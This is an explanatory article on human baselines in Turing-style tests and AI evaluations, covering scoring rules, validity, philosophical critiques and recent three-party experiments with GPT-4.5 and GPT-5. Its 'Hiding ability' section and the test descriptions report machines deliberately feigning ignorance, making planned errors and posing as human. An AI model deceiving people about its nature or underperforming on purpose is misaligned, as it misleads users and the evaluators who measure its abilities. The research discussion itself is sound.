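# Human baselines in Turing-style tests and AI capability evaluations

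## What a human baseline is and what can make it invalid

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions, which researchers use as the reference for an AI system's performance. It is usually a score from people who answered the same questions as a model, and the test's developers report it beside the model's score. People also serve as the reference in two older ways, which come from the Turing test, in which someone questions hidden partners by text and tries to tell the person from the machine. A person can be a hidden participant (or "witness") who competes with the machine to be judged human, or the judge who decides which is which. A judge who also asks the questions is called an interrogator.

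People in any of these roles can distort the comparison, even when the machine stays the same. If the human witness gives odd or lazy answers, the machine looks better next to them. If the judge isn't paying attention, the verdicts become closer to random, which helps any machine that a careful judge would have caught. And if the test-takers are tired, unqualified or rushing through for the money, the score to beat is too low.

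### Turing's game and its original baseline

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. He began with a game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, knows them only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. C asks questions, for instance about the length of X's hair, and receives typewritten answers so that the players' voices don't identify them. The man tries to make C choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can also warn C not to listen to the man, but this doesn't help because he can type the same warning.

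A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. The original human baseline was therefore the rate at which interrogators mistook the man for the woman. If they did so in 40 games out of 100, a machine would have to cause at least 40 errors per 100 games to meet Turing's criterion.

Commentators disagree about how much of this set-up Turing meant to keep, since later in the paper he has a man play B. Sterrett (1999), in *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence*, argues that Turing's paper contains two tests that are not equivalent, and that only the first, which has been neglected, uses a human's performance to set the standard. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, doubts that the machine was supposed to impersonate a woman in particular,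 but holds that the man-woman game is part of the protocol for scoring the test. On either view, a test that omits the man-woman game needs another standard for judging the machine's performance.

Very few people have measured this baseline. Adam, Hershberg and colleagues (2004) believed they were the first to do so, in *Testing the Turing Test*. Fourteen men and fourteen women answered the same 15 questions in writing, the men answering as if they were women. Ten women then compared the answers in pairs, one man's and one woman's, and tried to spot the man. On average, they were right in 58% of cases and wrong in 42%. Adam and colleagues concluded that men fail the Turing test, but they were treating a 50% error rate as the pass mark, whereas under Turing's criterion the pass mark is the 42% error rate that the men produced.

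The number is also weak evidence. The reported test statistic (2.02, with 9 degrees of freedom) is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, and the judges read fixed answers and could not ask follow-up questions. Adam and colleagues themselves point out that the woman is telling the truth and the man is not, so the judges may be detecting lies rather than poor imitation.

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran both games live and without a time limit in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, with 37 usable trials of each. All but one participant correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed.

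Turing's paper also contains a prediction that people often mistake for the test's criterion. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it fooled 33% of the judges, just over the 30% that the prediction implies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, the percentage and the five minutes are part of the prediction, and the test can be run with other values. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that Turing set neither a duration nor a number of games, and that in 1952 he thought a machine would need at least another 100 years to pass the unrestricted test. Since he expected machines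 to reach the 70% figure around 2000, he probably didn't intend it as the pass mark.

This leaves three scoring rules in use. The machine has to cause errors in 30% of games under the prediction, 42% under the criterion (using the 2004 measurement in place of the man-woman game), or 50% under the chance rule. A machine that fools interrogators 45% of the time passes under the first two rules and fails under the third. The choice matters less for recent systems such as GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, which passes under all three because interrogators judged it to be human in 73% of games (*Who are you?*, 2026).

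A passing score is harder to set when the interrogator talks to only one witness. Turing described such a version in 1952, with a jury as the judge, but gave no benchmark for it. Researchers who use it have had to choose either chance or the rate at which judges accept real people as human as the benchmark.

### Chance, ceiling, reliability and validity

The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A score means little without knowing how far above chance it is, and chance is a poor target. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen note in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that a witness who said nothing could reach 50%, because the interrogator would have to guess.

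The ceiling is the highest score that a test leaves room for. If the answer key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, someone who gets everything right scores 95%. Near the ceiling a test stops separating good performers from excellent ones, whether they are people or models. In conversation tests, real people land far below 100%: interrogators judged the human witnesses in Jones and Bergen's study to be human only 66% of the time. (This isn't a ceiling in the strict sense, since a machine can beat it.)

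Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. If twenty people average 75% and another twenty from the same pool average 60%, the baseline is unreliable. For *PICon* (2026), a test of whether chatbots with assigned personas stay consistent under questioning, researchers recruited people in five waves and stopped at 63 because the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave to the next. This is better than picking a number in advance, but the check is lenient because each comparison set the enlarged pool against the previous one, and most of the people were in both. A stable average also doesn't show how people outside the pool would perform, and here participants had recruited one another. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, that an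 AI system can also produce very different results when it repeats a task.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a puzzle site that tells players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs" because they finished a sudoku quickly. Their time may show that they are faster at sudoku, but it doesn't show that they are smarter. In a review of more than 400 AI benchmarks, the same researchers found that about half of the papers never clearly defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. They also warn about other skills that accidentally affect the score. For instance, a model that is bad at producing the required data format can score badly whatever ability is being tested.

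External validity is the degree to which a result holds in other settings. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They think it is fairly reasonable to infer that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions in a different format, which is a matter of external validity. Inferring "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning" from the same result is a much bigger leap, because reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad problems reveal little about these.

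### The choices behind a human score

Who should take the test depends on the claim the baseline is meant to support. Burnell and colleagues want to place AI systems within the range of ordinary human ability, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *AwarenessBench* (2026) instead tested twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers, which gives three baselines, and a model can score above one and below another. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began.

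People and models should also get the same instructions. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, came close to this. Its crowd workers read the same text as the models, but they clicked buttons to answer, while the models had to write structured data. The workers also got dummy questions that told them which answer to pick, so that the researchers could screen out anyone who wasn't reading. There is no standard equivalent for a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models start the task without such preparation. A model's low score may then reflect the conditions rather than its ability.

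A human baseline also depends on participants' time, pay and tools. Participants in *AwarenessBench* received $70 for a test that could take up to five hours ($14 an hour for the slowest), and only if their answers passed quality checks. They could use a calculator but no search engine or chatbot. The people who set the baseline for *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. Their results are therefore a baseline for a person *with* an AI assistant. This may well be the right comparison for a company deciding how to staff a project, but it can't show how a model compares with an unaided human. The specialists in *TasteVal* had an AI agent write their code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI.

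The last choice is how to combine individual results, which can change the baseline as much as the choice of people. *RAIL* (2026), a test of listening skills, averaged the answers of 24 ordinary adults on each item and scored the models on the same items. In *TasteVal*, the baseline is the best of at least two human attempts at each task. Taking the best attempt raises the baseline without any change in people's ability. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five about 1.16. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of people whom a system outperforms. They stop at the 99th percentile rather than the top human score because the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate.

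Readers can allow for most of these choices if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, tells developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the testing conditions. Developers should also report any important difference between the human and AI tests, and justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

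### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model and human participants answer the same yes-or-no questions under the same conditions. The model gets 82% right, individual people average 75%, a majority vote of five people gets 90%, and specialists average 96%.

The data support "above average" if the test is long enough. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the model's score is about 5 percentage points either way, so a 7-point lead is probably real. With 50 questions, the margin is about 11 points, and the lead could easily be luck.

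A model can also beat the human average while scoring lower than most of the people tested. Suppose five people score 85% and two others guess and score 50%. The mean is 75%, so a model that scores between 75% and 85% is above average but does worse than five of the seven people. An attention check that removed the two guessers would raise the baseline to 85%, and the model would then be below average.

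"Above a group" is false here, since 82% is less than 90%. The gap between 75% and 90% may look suspicious, but simple voting can produce it. If each of five people is right with probability 0.75 on every question, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.75^{k}\,0.25^{5-k}\approx 0.90.$$

Real people tend to share misconceptions, so the gain is usually smaller, and voting can even backfire. On a question that each person has only a 40% chance of getting right, the majority is right about 32% of the time. There is also some unfairness in setting five people against one run of a model. A fairer comparison might let the model answer five times and take its own majority vote, and the four numbers don't reveal how it would do. (Probably less well than five independent people of the same accuracy, as a model is likely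 to repeat its own mistakes.)

The model falls well short of "expert level". It scored 82% and the specialists scored 96%, which means it got 18 questions in 100 wrong, four and a half times as many as the specialists' 4. Even a model that scored 96% would only have matched specialists on these questions. Calling it an expert would require evidence that the questions represent specialists' work, much of which doesn't consist of answering yes-or-no questions.

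## Arguments about what passing for human can show

Turing's game can replace the question "Can machines think?" only if success in it is good evidence of thinking. Some critics argue that a machine could pass without thinking, and others argue that a thinking machine could fail.

### Turing's case for trusting behaviour

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that the same is true of other people, and that instead of arguing about it we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

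His argument has two stated premises: we credit other people with thought because of how they behave, and a machine could behave in the same way. It also needs an unstated premise, that the same evidence should count equally whether a person or a machine produces it.

Turing had fairly demanding behaviour in mind. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an interrogator asks a sonnet's author whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the witness says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing thought even Jefferson would be impressed by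 a machine that could keep giving answers like these.

The weak point is the premise that we judge other people by their behaviour alone. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, says we credit apes and dogs with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that their bodies resemble ours. Both reasons apply even more strongly to people, but only the first applies to a machine that converses well. Searle agrees that it would be rational to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person and we knew nothing else about it, but he thinks we should stop doing so once we learn that it is only following a program.

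Saygin, Cicekli and Akman explain in *Turing Test* that the philosopher James Moor defended the test in 1976 by treating a pass as inductive evidence of thought. Later discoveries about the machine's workings could therefore overturn the conclusion that it thinks. Another philosopher, Douglas Stalker, objected that a computer's program and physical structure explain its behaviour without any mention of thought. Moor answered that explanations at different levels needn't conflict, since a computer's circuits and its program can both explain what it does. Moor's argument is easier to defend than a definition of thinking as passing the test, but its strength depends on how plausibly something other than thought could produce the same conversation.

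### Passing without thinking

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every line. He first makes the view he is attacking as strong as he can. He leaves out judges, who can be fooled by a machine or prejudiced against one with an odd style, and supposes that there is some objective way to tell whether a reply is sensible. He also requires only the *capacity* to reply sensibly, because an intelligent being might be paralysed or see no advantage in acting intelligently. The view then becomes that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type.

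Block imagines a machine that looks up its replies in a list of conversations. People could type only a finite, though enormous, number of conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for the whole hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.

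One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*. This reply works against someone who defines intelligence by behaviour. It is much weaker against Moor's position, because a machine that can't exist is not a serious rival explanation for a real machine's conversation.

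Block also has a more practical suggestion, which turns on the human baseline. His machine never slips, but people misread sentences, get bored, ramble and complain about the test. To do only as well as most people, a machine might get by with far fewer stored conversations and some tricks borrowed from ELIZA. (ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting key words and turning the user's statements into questions.)

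Searle's argument goes further than Block's. Block allows that a machine with the right kind of processing could be intelligent, but Searle denies that running a program is ever enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows an English rulebook to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either. If he also answered questions in English, both sets of answers would pass the Turing test, but he would understand only the English ones.

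According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. This step is invalid as it stands, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a person's arm weighs four kilograms but the person doesn't. Searle's stronger argument is that his critics beg the question if their only reason for thinking that the system understands is that its answers are right, and neither side has an independent way to check whether it does.

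Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so no interrogator could discover the missing understanding. Even if he is right that the machine doesn't understand, a pass can still be good evidence of what it can do in conversation.

Another worry is that the test is too easy. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) count the philosopher Keith Gunderson among the critics who held this view because human judges are fallible. As Saygin and colleagues describe it, though, his 1964 objection was about how a result is produced, not about the judges' fallibility. Gunderson parodied the imitation game with one in which the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and tries to tell a man from a woman by how they step on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot might do as well as the man, but it wouldn't be imitating anyone, because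 "part of what things do is how they do it".

Gunderson also thought that one accomplishment couldn't establish something as general as thinking, just as a salesman can't show that a vacuum cleaner is "all-purpose" by having it pick up dust. John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine that played the imitation game well could do a great many things. His reply seems right if the game is a long interrogation on any subject, but much less convincing if it is five minutes of small talk.

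Hayes and Ford object in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that the test relies on fallible judges. A machine passes when judges fail to find a difference, and they may fail because they didn't look hard enough or didn't know what to look for. In the man-woman game, for instance, it helps to know that American women tend to use a wider range of colour words than men, such as "crimson" where a man would say "red". A pass is never final, because researchers could always discover another clue like this.

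Judges' standards also change. When ELIZA first appeared, some people found its conversation quite human. But Hayes and Ford report that in the Loebner competition, a Turing-style contest that began in 1991, judges recognized many programs as machines at the first hint of a resemblance to ELIZA. Some judges there mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the judges were just guessing. Interrogators picked it over the human witness in only 23% of rounds, so they weren't. This shows that they could catch a crude machine, but not that they would have caught a subtle one. A win rate well above 50%, such as GPT-4.5 achieved with a persona prompt, is harder to dismiss as a failure to find a difference, because it means the judges responded to a difference between the machine and the person but misread it. The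 machine fits their idea of a person better than real people do. With feedback, however, the same judges might learn to reverse their verdicts.

### Thinking without passing

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argues that hardly anything except a human could pass it. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight, so they certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would all fail, because the philosophers have devised a test for flying like a seagull rather than for flight in general.

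French argues that an interrogator could identify a machine by its lack of people's unconscious associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". The interrogator could measure such reaction times in a sample of people the day before the test, and then see which witness's times are closer to theirs. She could also ask the witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. People from the same culture tend to give similar answers, often without being able to explain them.

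French argues that these answers depend on a vast network of associations, which people build up by living in human bodies. Someone with eyes on their knees would build up a different network. He considers it virtually impossible to program the network into a machine that hadn't lived as we do. The rules of the test couldn't exclude such questions either, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems or analogies draw on the same associations. A decade later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) still held that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test.

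French's claim about programming has held up poorly. He pictured someone entering the associations by hand, but language models learn from huge amounts of text by people who have eaten bread and butter and hidden in piles of leaves, and their writing reflects many of their associations. GPT-4.5 passed without ever having had a human body. French could fairly reply that five minutes of ordinary chat is not the rigorous test he had in mind, since few interrogators bring survey data on people's associations.

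His scoring rule is also flawed, because it can favor a machine over a real person. The interrogator is supposed to pick whichever witness comes closer to the average answers of the people she surveyed, but individuals differ from the average. If a typical person's ratings differ from the average by 2 points and a machine has learned the averages to within 1 point, the interrogator will usually pick the machine as the human. It would be better to ask whether a witness's answers are as idiosyncratic as a real person's.

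A machine also has to lie, while its human rival can tell the truth. Turing recognised that the odds might be "weighted too heavily against the machine", and noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, but said that it needn't trouble us if some machine manages to play the game well anyway. His reply supports inferring intelligence from a pass, but a very intelligent machine could still fail. It might be bad at pretending, or it might refuse to lie and so lose as soon as someone asked whether it was human.

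Saygin and colleagues suggest that the original game was fairer in this respect, because the man who sets the machine's standard is also pretending to be someone he isn't. The usual modern version drops the man, so the machine is compared directly with someone who isn't pretending.

### Hiding ability

Passing for human can also require a machine to conceal what it does well. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't remark on the mistake, but later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately get some arithmetic wrong to confuse the interrogator. Making deliberate mistakes like this is now known as artificial stupidity. Hayes and Ford mention a Loebner winner that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced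 and corrected it at human typing speed.

Language models face the same pressure over a much wider range of subjects. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were especially likely to be right when they based their verdict on something a witness didn't know. A model that can answer more questions than most people therefore has to respond to some of them as if it couldn't. They also delayed each model's messages according to their length, since instant replies would have revealed that the witness was a model.

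Feigned ignorance makes a pass almost useless as a measure of ability, though delayed answers do little harm. When the interrogator in Turing's dialogue asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and says, "I never could write poetry." A machine might give this answer whether or not it could write a sonnet. A pass therefore sets no upper limit on a machine's ability. It also doesn't guarantee any minimum skill at poetry or arithmetic, because an interrogator may accept an excuse that a human could have given.

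Saygin and colleagues defend such tricks by pointing out that programmers can turn them off once the machine has passed. But measuring the machine's full ability then takes a second test, with the tricks turned off. Hayes and Ford compare the whole exercise to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane, and complain that it rewards "an artificial con artist". *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about the purpose of AI research, arguing that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

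### Performance and competence

Ordinary benchmarks reward models for doing as well as they can, not for imitating human weakness. But a model can still score low on a task it has the ability to do. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity that a system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Someone who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head may still know how to multiply, and would get the right answer with pencil and paper.

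*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between what a system knows and what it does. It calls a comparison "species-fair" if both sides face similar constraints on showing what they know, and it applies the idea to image recognition. If a slight change to a picture alters a program's answer but not a person's, the program may have a poorer grasp of what the picture shows, or it may have received exact values for every pixel while the change was too faint for a human eye to register.

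On this view, when a machine fails where people succeed, researchers should check whether something superficial caused the failure before they conclude that the machine lacks the ability. They should do the same when people fail where a machine succeeds, because the people may have run out of time or forgotten the instructions.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models and describe two forms of "anthropocentric bias". The first is to overlook incidental obstacles, such as an unfamiliar answer format, that prevent a model from showing a competence it has. This matters when a model fails where people succeed. The second is to dismiss a model's success because its method differs from ours, which matters most when the model does at least as well as people. For example, a program that adds by a method people don't use can still add, provided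 the method works for any numbers.

This can be reconciled with Block's view that his machine is unintelligent because of how it produces its answers. Block also says that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds work differently from ours. His specific objection to the machine is that it only repeats what its programmers worked out. A critic who wants to discount a model's success likewise needs to find a particular fault in its method, such as breaking down on unfamiliar questions.

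The human side of the comparison can be biased too. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that researchers examine machines' performance sceptically but rarely ask how the human performance was selected and scored. He uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. For instance, a critic might fault a model for being distracted by irrelevant details in a question while assuming, without checking, that the same details don't distract people.

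These arguments could excuse any failure. Defenders can blame a model's poor score on the format, or people's poor scores on the time limit. Such an excuse deserves weight only if whoever offers it identifies a constraint and predicts that removing it will raise the score. If a model still fails after clearer instructions, some worked examples and plenty of room to answer, it probably lacks the ability.

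### Which claims experiments could test

The claim that an incidental obstacle lowered a score is easy to test in principle, by removing the obstacle for people and models alike and seeing whose scores improve. Hayes and Ford's objection can also be tested. If gullible judges explain a pass, the machine's win rate should drop when the judges are experts, have longer to ask questions or earn money for correct verdicts. If the win rate stays the same, the objection is much weaker, though someone could always propose a better judge.

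To test French's claim, researchers could invent several hundred names and odd pairings of categories, then collect ratings from people and models. French would be wrong that human experience is needed if the models' ratings varied from item to item as people's do and fell within the range of individual differences. The items would have to be new, so that no model could have seen people's ratings of them. New questions also help address the realistic version of Block's worry, that a system is repeating stored answers. Researchers can look for further evidence in the system's internal processing.

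Researchers could also measure how much ability an imitation hides by giving a model the same questions twice, once with instructions to pass for human and once with instructions to answer as well as possible. The measure would be the difference between its two scores.

No experiment of this kind could refute Searle, because he already grants that the machine gives every right answer. Such experiments also couldn't refute Turing's polite convention, because it is a proposal about what to conclude from behaviour and doesn't predict how a machine will behave.

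## Live conversations between judges, people and machines

### Contests and misjudged people

Before language models, the machines that did best in live tests often played a character who had an excuse for odd answers. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby created PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who compared typed interviews with PARRY and with real patients couldn't reliably tell which were which. Both a paranoid patient and a program that hasn't understood a question may dodge it or suddenly change the subject. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot of the 2014 announcement, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age could explain gaps in his knowledge and whose nationality could explain mistakes in his English.

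The chatbot Eugene fooled 10 of 30 judges. The 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 19% to 51%, so the contest was too small to show whether Eugene would fool more than 30% of judges in the long run.

Organisers of the Loebner competition called the hidden people "confederates", and judges sometimes mistook one for a machine. Researchers now call this error the confederate effect. An early case was a woman who wrote long, informative paragraphs. The competition also gave a prize to the confederate who seemed most human to the judges, and the writer Brian Christian won it in 2009. People evidently differ in how human they seem, so a machine's result depends partly on which people it is compared with.

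### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is human. The largest so far is *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it and held over 10 million conversations in the first month. Each chat lasted two minutes, and players took strict turns with little time or space for each message. The bots had made-up backstories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game.

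Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games with a bot, so the bots' pass rate was 40%. The 68% averages games with people and games with bots, so players must have been right about people more than 68% of the time. People's pass rate was therefore at least 28 percentage points higher than the bots'. With so many games, chance can't explain the gap. The format probably made it smaller, since a bot has few opportunities to make a revealing mistake in two minutes of very short messages.

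Jones and Bergen found similar human pass rates in five-minute conversations. In their 2023 study, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, against 66% for people. In a 2024 follow-up, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises, the rates were 54% for GPT-4, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people. GPT-4 passes the 2024 test under the chance rule but fails if the standard is the human pass rate, which was 13 points higher. Interrogators also mistook a third of the people for machines, so the confederate effect isn't limited to a few unusual contestants.

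In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. This is usually harder for the machine than a two-party test, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person instead of with a mental picture of how people talk. The interrogator also knows that exactly one witness is human, and so can't call both of them human. In a two-party test, an interrogator who called everyone human would give every witness, including ELIZA, a pass rate of 100%.

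For these reasons, a pass rate from one design can't be set beside a win rate from the other. A simple model gives an idea of how far apart they are. Suppose that each conversation leaves an impression of humanness, and that these impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for people and machines. A judge with one witness says "human" if the impression is above some threshold, and a judge with two witnesses picks the one who made the stronger impression. If people pass at rate $p_H$ and the machine at rate $p_M$, then

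$$\text{win rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_M)-\Phi^{-1}(p_H)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a proportion. For GPT-4, with 54% against 67%, the formula gives a win rate of about 41%. For ELIZA, with 22% against 67%, it gives about 20%, close to the 23% that Jones and Bergen later measured with other participants. The model is crude, since judges may think differently when they have two witnesses in front of them. It does show why 50% means something different in each design. A win rate of 50% corresponds to a pass rate equal to that of real people, which was 67% in 2024.

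### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known tests of this kind, which first appeared in a 2025 preprint. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (average age 21), who received course credit, and 158 people (average age 39) from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, so interrogators always questioned people from their own group.

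Each interrogator had two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. Messages could be at most 300 characters long, and neither side could send two in a row. After five minutes, or sooner if they had decided, interrogators picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They got no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Across 1,023 games, the median was eight messages in 4.2 minutes, so a typical interrogator saw only about four replies from each witness. Most interrogators used at least some of their messages for small talk.

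Each language model received one of two prompts. The short one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also contained the instructions given to human participants, a description of the interface, recent news and some facts that any participant would know, such as the payment or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona, and the two models that used it, after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The win rates come from new games, so this selection doesn't inflate them, but they are results for carefully chosen combinations of model and prompt.

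The delay before each machine reply increased with the number of characters in the interrogator's message, which a person would have to read, and in the reply, which a person would have to type.

The table gives the number of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 (73%) |
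| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 (38%) |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 (22%) |

For GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 78%, far above the 50% expected from guessing. Each interrogator played only one game against this witness, so repeat games by a few gullible people can't explain the result. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, so neither group was guessing. The transcripts are public, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of them to test automated judges.

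The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With the short prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. If Jones and Bergen had tried only the short prompt, they would have found no model that passed with both groups. They argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions (someone had to write ELIZA's rules too) and because developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This seems right, as long as the claim is about the model together with its prompt. In UC San Diego's article about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do it on their own.

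Comparing results across studies can be misleading. GPT-4o had a 77% pass rate with a persona prompt in an earlier two-party test, and a 22% win rate with the short prompt in the three-party test. Because both the prompt and the test design changed, it is impossible to tell from these two rates how much either change mattered.

LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% is also misleading. It suggests that interrogators could barely tell LLaMa from a person, but the rate was 45% among students and 65% among online workers, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. In principle, even a win rate of exactly 50% could come from one group that usually spots the machine and another that usually mistakes it for the human.

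### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third study, with 205 online workers and 396 games, because critics could object that five minutes is too short to find a machine's weaknesses. Every conversation lasted a full 15 minutes, and the median number of messages per conversation rose to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

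Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). The 95% interval for GPT-5 is about 51% to 67%, and Jones and Bergen call its lead over human witnesses marginally significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Both language models still passed by the chance rule, so the short time limit alone doesn't explain the earlier passes.

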